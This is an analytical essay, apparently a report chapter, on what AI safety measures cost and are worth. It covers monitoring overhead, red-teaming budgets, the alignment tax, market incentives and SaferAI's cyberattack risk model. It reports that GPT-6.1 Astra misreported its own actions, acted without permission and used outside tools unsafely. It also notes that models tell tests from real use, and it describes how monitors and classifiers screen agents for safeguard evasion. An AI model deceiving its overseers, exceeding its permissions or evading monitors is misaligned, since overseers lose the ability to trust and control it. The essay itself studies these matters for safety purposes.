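OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and adds that it varies substantially between workloads. The percentage applies only to compute used to run the monitored models, not to update them. This is much less than all of OpenAI's compute, and it seems to be less even than the total for the training runs that the monitoring covers. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at each task count as inference, but the updates that follow do not. If the attempts take 60% of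 a run's compute, 20% overhead on them adds 12% to the run's total compute.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* turned the figure into "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". That would be wrong even if OpenAI monitored everything on the cluster, because 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of work are a sixth of the total.

OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. On 7 August it added all tool use by Astra, a more capable model that was then unreleased. It did not say how much of its compute this uses. At first the expense fell on research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the company would not bill customers for it. But according to *Exstill* (2026),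 a paper on AI hardware, OpenAI has since added monitoring to all tool use in Astra's external deployment, which uses a significant amount of compute.

That could cost much more. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* cites a report that OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue from paying users after server costs in October 2025. If that still holds, compute costs 30 cents of each dollar, and a 20% overhead on all of it would cost another 6 cents. At Anthropic, whose margin was expected to be 53% by the end of that year, the same overhead would cost more than 9 cents.

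Overhead on this scale isn't entirely new for OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that Safety Reasoner, a model that reviews content against written policies, had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. If that total includes the reviewing, Safety Reasoner added as much as 19% to the compute used for everything else (16/84).

OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's classifiers both start with a cheap check on the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more expensive systems. OpenAI's monitoring costs 20%, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, probably because its task is harder. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow class of dangerous information, while OpenAI's investigators examine an agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Research workloads probably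 also raise more alarms than ordinary customer use does.

The monitoring also needs staff. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so covering one in each of the three teams would take about 15. At the $1 million per person assumed earlier, that's $15 million a year, though people on call can do other work between alarms. A false alarm that nobody clears in time also leaves chips idle, which would cost $20,000 an hour for a run on 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

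### When cheaper monitoring pays for itself

Suppose a developer has to monitor work that uses $1 billion of compute a year.

| Overhead rate | Annual cost | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 million | – |
| 5% | $50 million | $150 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $40 million |

A research project to get from 20% to 5% might cost $25 million. If it succeeds, it pays for itself in two months. Counting only the first year's savings, it's worth trying if its chance of success is better than one in six.

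If the cheaper monitoring catches just as much, the project's net value is the saving minus the cost of the research, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster to calculate it. But this works only if the monitoring is compulsory, by law or by a company rule that leadership won't drop. Otherwise an executive could save the whole $200 million by switching the monitoring off, and the safety team would have to argue about risk again to keep it.

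The savings may be worth more than the table shows when compute is scarce, because a developer that can't buy more chips can use the ones it frees to serve customers. But the savings shrink as the overhead falls. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would save only $5 million a year, so another $25 million project would take five years to pay for itself unless the bill grew. The argument from savings also doesn't support building new safeguards or researching problems that no safeguard addresses yet, so a safety team that relies on it too much may end up working mainly on cutting costs.

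### What evaluations cost

The cost of evaluations depends on how many models and safeguards a company tests, and hardly at all on how many customers it has. Detailed budgets are scarce, but the two classifier papers give some idea of the cost of red-teaming, a kind of evaluation in which people try to break a system.

For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The company paid them $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour. The rate was this low because the company offered bounties of up to $15,000 for successful reports, and most of the work earned nothing. At $200 an hour, the same work would have cost $944,000.

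For the 2026 comparison, testers made about 1.7 million attempts on the four designs. At an invented price of 30 cents per attempt, the compute would have cost about $500,000. The company's own staff probably cost more than either the testers or the compute. The 2026 paper has 29 authors. If each spent three months on the work, at a full cost of $1 million per person per year, their time would have cost about $7 million, but that includes designing the classifiers as well as testing them.

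Even with generous assumptions, testing a safeguard costs a few million dollars, while running one with a 20% overhead can cost hundreds of millions. But a company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the safeguard or the attackers improve. Monitoring also makes some evaluations more expensive. OpenAI's monitoring rules cover tool-using evaluations of its stronger models, so an evaluation that used $10 million of inference would now cost about $12 million at the average rate. Many evaluations also had to wait for more secure computing environments, although OpenAI says it is moving safety and alignment work to them first.

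### Cheap safeguards and effective ones

An executive who compares only overhead rates will choose the cheapest safeguard, which may not be the one that works. *Exstill* argues that almost every way of making these systems cheaper "buys its saving with a loss elsewhere". For example, when a cheap check decides which cases reach an expensive classifier, the classifier can't catch what the check misses. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which passing on more cases costs more but catches more harmful content. A manager under pressure to save money could cut the overhead by changing one setting, and people outside the team might not notice until something went wrong.

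But cheaper safeguards can work nearly as well. In the GPU paper's tests, changing that setting made almost no difference to accuracy on most kinds of content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which a probe backed by an expensive classifier kept most of that classifier's performance for little more than the cost of the probe. Spending more doesn't guarantee better results either. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons through a written policy before classifying content, acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. The cheapest of Anthropic's four designs had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses.

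That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the production version. If they were finding weaknesses at the same rate as in the old design, and the attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The production version is probably better than the old design and certainly much cheaper to run, but the test results aren't enough to rank it reliably against the other two.

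A fair comparison must also include expected loss. Suppose a developer with an annual compute bill of $500 million can choose between a safeguard with a 5% overhead and one with 1%. The cheaper one saves $20 million a year. If an incident would cost $2 billion, as in the earlier example, the saving is worthwhile only if the cheaper safeguard raises the yearly probability of an incident by less than one percentage point. If the developer counts only its own $500 million share of the loss, that threshold rises to four points. The objection is therefore strongest where most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as it would with a chemical weapon.

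The best protection is to decide how well a safeguard must perform before anyone looks for savings, and to have it tested by people who aren't responsible for the compute bill. The testers also need to make enough attempts to notice a difference. In Anthropic's case, about 250,000 attempts instead of 198,000 would have cut the 12% chance to 5%. At the testers' pace, the extra attempts would have taken roughly 500 hours, or $100,000 at $200 an hour.

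## When safety work improves the product: human feedback and GPT-6.1 Astra

Leadership pays for classifiers and monitoring to avoid losses. Other safety work may pay for itself if customers want the same qualities in a model as safety researchers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *Fortune* that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires such models too.

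If he is right, the commercial gain in the net-value formula exceeds the cost, and even an executive who thinks the risk of catastrophe is zero should fund the work. Suppose a law firm gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year, and each failure costs the firm $200 to find and fix. If alignment work cuts the failure rate from 5% to 3%, the firm saves $40,000 a year, so the developer could charge the firm up to $4 more per task. The firm may also save money by checking less of the agent's work.

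Amodei sells the models he describes, and some customers may choose Claude simply because it writes good code. But his argument has at least one strong precedent.

### Human feedback as product training

Training on human feedback began as alignment research. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People picked the better clip in each of about 900 pairs of short clips. The researchers wanted a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula.

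OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text. It might respond to an instruction with more instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly.

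The researchers did this with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Contractors then compared the models' answers, mostly to prompts like those OpenAI's customers sent. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

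A model with a hundredth of the parameters costs very roughly a hundredth as much to run, so this was an excellent commercial result. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT also took little compute, about 65 petaflop/s-days, or less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. That figure leaves out the second model, the experiments and the contractors' pay. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Human feedback then became a standard part of product training, so safety teams no longer had to argue for it.

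After the new training, InstructGPT did score below GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training greatly reduced the losses but did not remove all of them. Askell and colleagues had studied the tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), but InstructGPT became a famous example of it. The researchers cared about the tax because developers may not adopt an alignment method that makes their models much less capable.

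OpenAI's spending on InstructGPT had mixed results for safety. The model made up facts less often than GPT-3. But when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, it gave more toxic answers than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. That improvement helps the person giving the instructions, but may not help other people.

Human feedback is also an unusually favourable example. People remember it because it worked, while many other alignment projects from the same years never improved a product. A safety team that cites InstructGPT to support a new proposal still has to explain why customers would notice the results of the proposed work.

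### The alignment tax in reasoning models

Recent studies look for the tax in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the fall in a model's reasoning score caused by safety training:

Safety tax = score before safety training − score after it

If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

For *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers gave reasoning models extra training on one of two sets of safety examples. SafeChain contains answers with written-out reasoning, while DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse. Both made the models significantly safer and worse at reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the more the training improved safety, the more it harmed reasoning.

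The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss, which is probably too strong. *SafeChain* had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests. Other researchers have found a better trade-off with shorter reasoning in the safety examples. One method freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while the safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* proposes choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check. Still, the survey says that a slight loss remained even with the mitigation methods it covers.

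*Mitigating Safety Tax* notes that training on reasoning examples can severely damage a model's safety. A developer may therefore have to repeat safety training after each round of product training, and incur the safety tax again each time.

A developer can estimate the cost of the tax by converting it into delay. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on a test from 80 to 76, and the developer's models normally gain two points a month. The tax then delays the product by two months, which a finance department can price like any other delay. The conversion is crude, because customers may not care about the skills the test measures.

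These experiments add safety training to models that others have already finished. A frontier developer that plans both kinds of training together can probably reduce the loss in capability, but developers rarely publish the comparison. Anthropic does seem to expect some loss. It warns in its IPO prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

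### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of an alignment failure. OpenAI had designed the model to do more complex work with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe.

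Amodei's argument applies to part of this case. A business that gives an agent hours of unsupervised work needs an honest account of what the agent did, so an agent that misreports its work is a defective product as well as a safety problem.

GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within scope is harder to fit with the claim that safety work improves the product. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Customers want agents that push through obstacles. If an agent finishes a job by using a service it had no permission to use, the customer may be happy, while the owner of the service bears the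 harm.

OpenAI hasn't said what the model cost to train or what it expected to earn from it, so this example uses invented figures to show how such a failure reduces revenue. Suppose a developer spent $300 million on a base model and $100 million on later training that taught it to act as an agent. The developer expected the new model to earn $20 million a week more than the current one for 26 weeks, or $520 million in total, before a successor replaced it.

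- If the fault lies in the later training, and repeating that takes ten weeks and $100 million, shelving the model costs 10 × $20 million + $100 million = $300 million.
- If the fault lies in the base model and the developer abandons it, shelving costs the whole $520 million.

Neither sum includes the original $400 million. The developer has spent it whatever happens next, and the $520 million was supposed to pay it back, so adding it would count the same money twice. Because the current model stays on sale, the loss includes only the extra profit the new model would have made. If customers leave for a rival during the ten weeks, the developer should add the profit it would have made from them to the loss.

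In the first case, the base model is still usable, so the developer recovers three-quarters of what it spent on training. OpenAI seems to be closer to this case. It plans to find out what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model, and Digital Trends reports that this work could help shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI also keeps what it learned from experiments, and Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs take only a small part of its research compute.

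A repaired model loses value quickly, though. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If OpenAI's customers switch to newer models as fast, a model that needs three months of repairs may lose half of the period when it would sell best.

The example also shows how to value alignment work without estimating catastrophic risk. If better methods would raise a model's chance of passing its release tests from 80% to 90%, and a failure costs $300 million, the methods are worth $30 million per release. Like the savings from cheaper monitoring, this value depends on leadership keeping its standard fixed. Lowering the standard would risk a more expensive failure later. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that problems discovered after release could force it to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant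 expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### A model of what the market will fund

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety companies would buy if they cared only about profit, in a supply chain with one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider pays nothing for the accident, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model.

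The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm then adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Safety spending buys training examples, which make accidents rarer, with diminishing returns:

Accident cost per unit sold = b / Nᵝ, where N = k + nᵖ

Here b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly extra examples help. The firm has k examples of its own, and the provider has n. The exponent p is between 0 and 1 because general examples are less useful to a travel agency than its own. If p is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a firm as much as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples help every firm at once.

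The firm adds examples until the next one costs more than it saves, which happens at

N = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an example and A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. With β = 1, accidents that cost four times as much lead the firm to want twice as many examples. If the provider supplies some of them, the firm buys correspondingly fewer. So extra spending by the provider makes the product safer only after the firms have stopped spending.

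Competition raises safety spending because a safer firm has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so each firm spends more than would maximise the industry's total profit. But with more rivals, each firm also sells less and so gains less from safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β = 1 and a provider that supplies less safety than the firms want.

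| Competing firms | Safety level N (two firms = 100) | Compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15% higher | 13% lower |
| 5 | 83 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| 8 | 72 | 83% higher | 1% higher |

Market welfare is profit plus the benefit consumers get from the products. It leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so the last column understates how much safety would be best for everyone.

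The provider's position is the closest to a frontier developer's, and it may well spend too little on safety. It pays for all of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges subscriptions, bargaining gives it half of the gain, and p = 0.5. While the firms are still buying examples of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise joint profit. The firms would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each bargains separately. The provider spends more when it charges subscriptions than when it charges per token, because per-token fees discourage use.

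A minimum safety standard for the firms' products changes nothing if they already meet it. A stricter one raises the firms' safety level, and the provider spends at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's own model never lowers the combined safety level, and a moderate one can even raise the industry's profit, because it provides shared safety work that the firms failed to buy together. But very strict standards can make the model unprofitable, so firms stop using it or the provider leaves the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

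Several of the assumptions matter for frontier developers. The main model has a single provider, so it leaves out the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes that the firms are identical, that access to the model doesn't let one firm drive out the rest, and that regulators enforce standards perfectly. It also assumes that extra safety data never makes the model less useful, since each company has already chosen its preferred balance and can use known methods to limit the alignment tax. The studies of reasoning models give some reason to doubt this last assumption. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. So the paper supports Amodei's argument for everyday reliability, but it can't show that the market would pay to prevent a disaster.

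### Harms that buyers don't see or don't bear

Buyers can reward only the reliability they can observe. A customer that gives an agent 100,000 tasks a year will easily notice if the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, because it will have 1,000 fewer failures to deal with. But if the agent does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, the customer would see this about once a century and couldn't tell that model from one ten times safer. A developer whose customers run 10 billion tasks a year would have about 1,000 disasters a year with the worse model and 100 with the safer one. The developer has good reason to care about this difference but can't easily charge customers for it.

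A developer could publish test results or pay an outside evaluator to vouch for its model. Either would help with harms to the buyers themselves, but much less with harms to other people, because a buyer may fully understand those harms and still not want to pay to prevent them.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model released in June 2026. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days for Fable and the more restricted Mythos. It did this to detect new kinds of cyberattack, whose victims would mostly be outsiders. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic predicted the rule would be unpopular and would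 "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

Competitors didn't follow. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was building a replacement for its rule. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* says the company spent hundreds of hours with customers on the replacement and won't charge for it. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

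The rule probably cost Anthropic some sales, but nobody outside the company can say how many. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, discusses Fable's data-retention problems on page 49, according to the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter lists these problems among several possible reasons why revenue grew by only 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, along with customers' dislike of some Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A loss equal to 1% of that quarter's revenue would be $168 million.

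Anthropic began introducing the replacement in November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but on their own cloud services and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data periodically and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack. Anthropic can't read the conversations behind the alert, and the customer decides how to respond. This should work well against an intruder who has stolen a customer's account, but it is probably weaker than the original rule if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. If customers come to expect that as well, a developer that insists on access to their data to investigate possible attacks will lose more business.

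## Estimating expected losses: a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

When customers won't pay to prevent a harm, the case for preventing it rests on the expected loss, which has to be calculated from estimated probabilities and costs. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published an unusually detailed attempt at this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

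Both papers criticize developers' safety policies for setting limits based on a model's capabilities rather than the risk it poses. A developer that never measures this risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it. Cyberattacks are a good case for trying to measure risk because criminals carry them out constantly and most of the harm can be measured in dollars.

### Choosing scenarios and setting a baseline

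A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The lists in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The modellers dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI, and kept nine. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, who redirects a company's invoices by email, to a state's best hackers, who steal weapons designs. The other seven scenarios are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, flooding a company's systems with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

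The modellers then split each scenario into four factors:

Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several stages, such as breaking in, gaining administrator access and copying files. The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the previous ones, so small improvements at each stage compound. If AI raises the chance of passing each of three stages from 50% to 60%, the chance of passing all three rises from 12.5% to 21.6%.

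The next step is to estimate a baseline, the loss if attackers got no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues published their full working for ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. They started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from the groups that make it, and assumed that about 200 of these were skilled gangs of ten. They estimated that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remaining gangs break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs.

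| Baseline input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, counting victims who refuse to pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

If each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed 128 times. At about $0.8 million per successful attack, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

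Very few of the model's inputs come from direct counts, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The modellers made three rough estimates of the number of attempts: 150 from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs to be paid to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The estimate of 350 is based on a success rate of about 10%. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, the same calculation would give about 550.

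The records are also ambiguous. Affiliates of LockBit, a large ransomware group, each had about three victims a year. In one part of their calculation, the modellers treated an affiliate as one person, which would give a gang of ten at least 30 successes a year, compared with about 13 in the model. In another part, they counted a whole gang as one affiliate, which would give each gang only about three. The model's figure could therefore be less than half the true one or about four times as high.

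Because data are scarce, the modellers give ranges and have a specialist review each baseline. They tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read carefully, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right. They also checked the model's ransom total against an outside estimate. The ten gangs in the model, with 100 criminals between them, would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to an assumed 3,000 criminals worldwide, that makes $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. But this check leaves out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the loss in the model.

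### Linking test scores to attacks

To add AI to the baseline, the modellers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts questions such as how many gangs there would be, or how likely a gang would be to break in, if an AI system could reliably do every task up to a given difficulty.

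The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their estimates. Because each round required 50 estimates per person, the experts covered only the scenario about ransomware at small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

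The modellers tried both human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated figures may be too low. But the human figures aren't obviously better. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

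Critics can object that the model's estimates are all opinion. The modellers reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data is scarce, and that publishing each number lets critics find the exact estimate they disagree with. This is an advantage over a report that just calls a risk "significant". But it helps settle the disagreement only if someone has better evidence, which nobody has for many of the model's inputs.

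Splitting the loss into many parts may not make the estimate more accurate. In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, Jakub Krys, one of the modellers, said it was unclear whether the gains from detailed estimates remain when the parts are recombined. He cited a textbook in favour of detailed estimates but noted that its evidence is old. His better argument is that the parts, unlike a single overall guess, show where the loss comes from. For example, a safety team that knows AI mostly helps criminals break in can concentrate on blocking that kind of help.

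The link between benchmark scores and real crime is probably weaker than the experts estimated. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI model can deceive people or negotiate a ransom. The modellers used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays because it includes cryptography puzzles, and they admit that the fit is poor. Scores can also understate what an AI model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. The model of cyberattacks, however, overstates the risk in one respect, because it leaves out any new defences that companies adopt in response.

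Murray and colleagues would prefer experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, but these are expensive, and nobody can run one on a foreign intelligence service. Nor can experiments test models that don't exist yet, whereas experts can estimate what would follow if a future model solved harder tasks. These are good reasons to use benchmarks for now. The forecasts can also be checked against yearly damage figures. If the risk model predicts a tenfold rise and the figures barely change, the modellers will know that something is wrong.

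### The results and their spread

The last step combines the estimates by simulation. A computer picks one of the experts at random, draws a value for each input from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution of losses. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges so that an optimist's estimates don't cancel out a pessimist's.

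The model multiplies four factors, so their errors compound. If each could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the estimate could be off by roughly a factor of four either way when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they all go in the same direction.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. The rise was largest for the amateur's email fraud. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware at large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the experts' ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges. The narrower ranges excluded high values and lowered the average, so some of the fall comes from the method rather than AI.

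For ransomware at small companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate in the top row is about 200 times the low one. The expected loss is higher than the $103 million in the middle, because it is an average and the high values pull it up. The modellers calculate the average of an input as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the number of gangs were between 1 and 40 and most likely 10, the average would be 13.5. The gap between the average and the middle estimate is much bigger for the total loss. If the losses in the top row follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for quantities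 with a few very high values, their average is about $450 million.

For the same reason, the $1 million difference between the $102 million baseline and the $103 million figure does not measure how much AI adds to losses. The baseline is the product of the most likely inputs, while the $103 million figure comes from the simulation.

The modellers largely accept the criticism that figures like these are falsely precise. For now, they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but recommend them for comparisons, such as working out which attacks to defend against first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another SaferAI paper, says that precise numbers aren't always feasible or appropriate, citing Britain's National Risk Register, which sorts risks into bands of likelihood and impact. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which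 also tries to turn tests of AI hacking into estimates of risk, warns that its figures are highly uncertain because it drew on few experts and fragmentary evidence.

The estimates also go out of date. The BountyBench score for "the best systems" came from OpenAI's o3 because the modellers had no results for newer models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers' own descriptions of how attackers might use AI also need regular updating.

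The most serious weakness concerns rare disasters. The modellers asked experts for the uncertainty around an average, not the range of losses possible in a given year. Suppose ordinary attacks cost $100 million every year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion attack. The expected annual loss is $100 million + $500 million = $600 million. An expert who considered only ordinary attacks would miss five-sixths of that loss, but the estimate would look accurate in most years.

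Both SaferAI papers concede this point and recommend modelling the extremes separately. Murray and colleagues add that leaders may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some amount. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also calls for models that produce such probabilities, which leadership could compare with a risk limit. These probabilities would be harder to estimate than the average loss, because there are even fewer past disasters than past attacks to learn from.

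### Adding a safeguard

None of the nine scenarios includes a developer's safeguards. The modellers assumed that attackers could use all of an AI system's capabilities, because people were still bypassing the safeguards on even the most advanced models. They suggest that later versions could multiply the harm by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The following example does this for a single developer, using only illustrative numbers.

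| Input | Without AI | With the developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance of breaking in | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then taking control of the network | 50% | 64% |
| Chance of then stealing and encrypting the data | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of success overall | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $240 million |

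The AI model adds $140 million a year in losses. If a safeguard reduces the probability that a gang gets unrestricted access to it from 100% to 40%, the expected added loss falls by 60%, or $84 million a year. The other $100 million in annual losses does not change, because those crimes do not require AI.

Some of the gangs that lose access will switch to another company's model. If these gangs cause half of the $84 million in damage anyway, the safeguard prevents only $42 million.

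| Expected loss per year | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Crime that needs no AI | $100 million | $100 million |
| Added by the developer's model | $140 million | $56 million |
| Added by other models after gangs switch | – | $42 million |
| Total | $240 million | $198 million |

Almost all of this is third-party loss. The ransoms and recovery costs fall on the companies that the gangs attack, and the SaferAI figures include no cost to a developer. If the developer bears 5% of the damage that its own model adds, through lawsuits and lost customers, its company loss is $7 million a year without the safeguard and $2.8 million with it.

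If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it is worth $32 million a year counting everyone's losses, but it leaves the developer $5.8 million worse off. To break even, the developer would have to bear about 12% of the damage its model adds. This figure stays the same even if gangs switch to a competitor's model, because the developer is no longer responsible for their attacks. A developer that counts only its own losses may therefore accept a safeguard that mostly sends criminals to a competitor.

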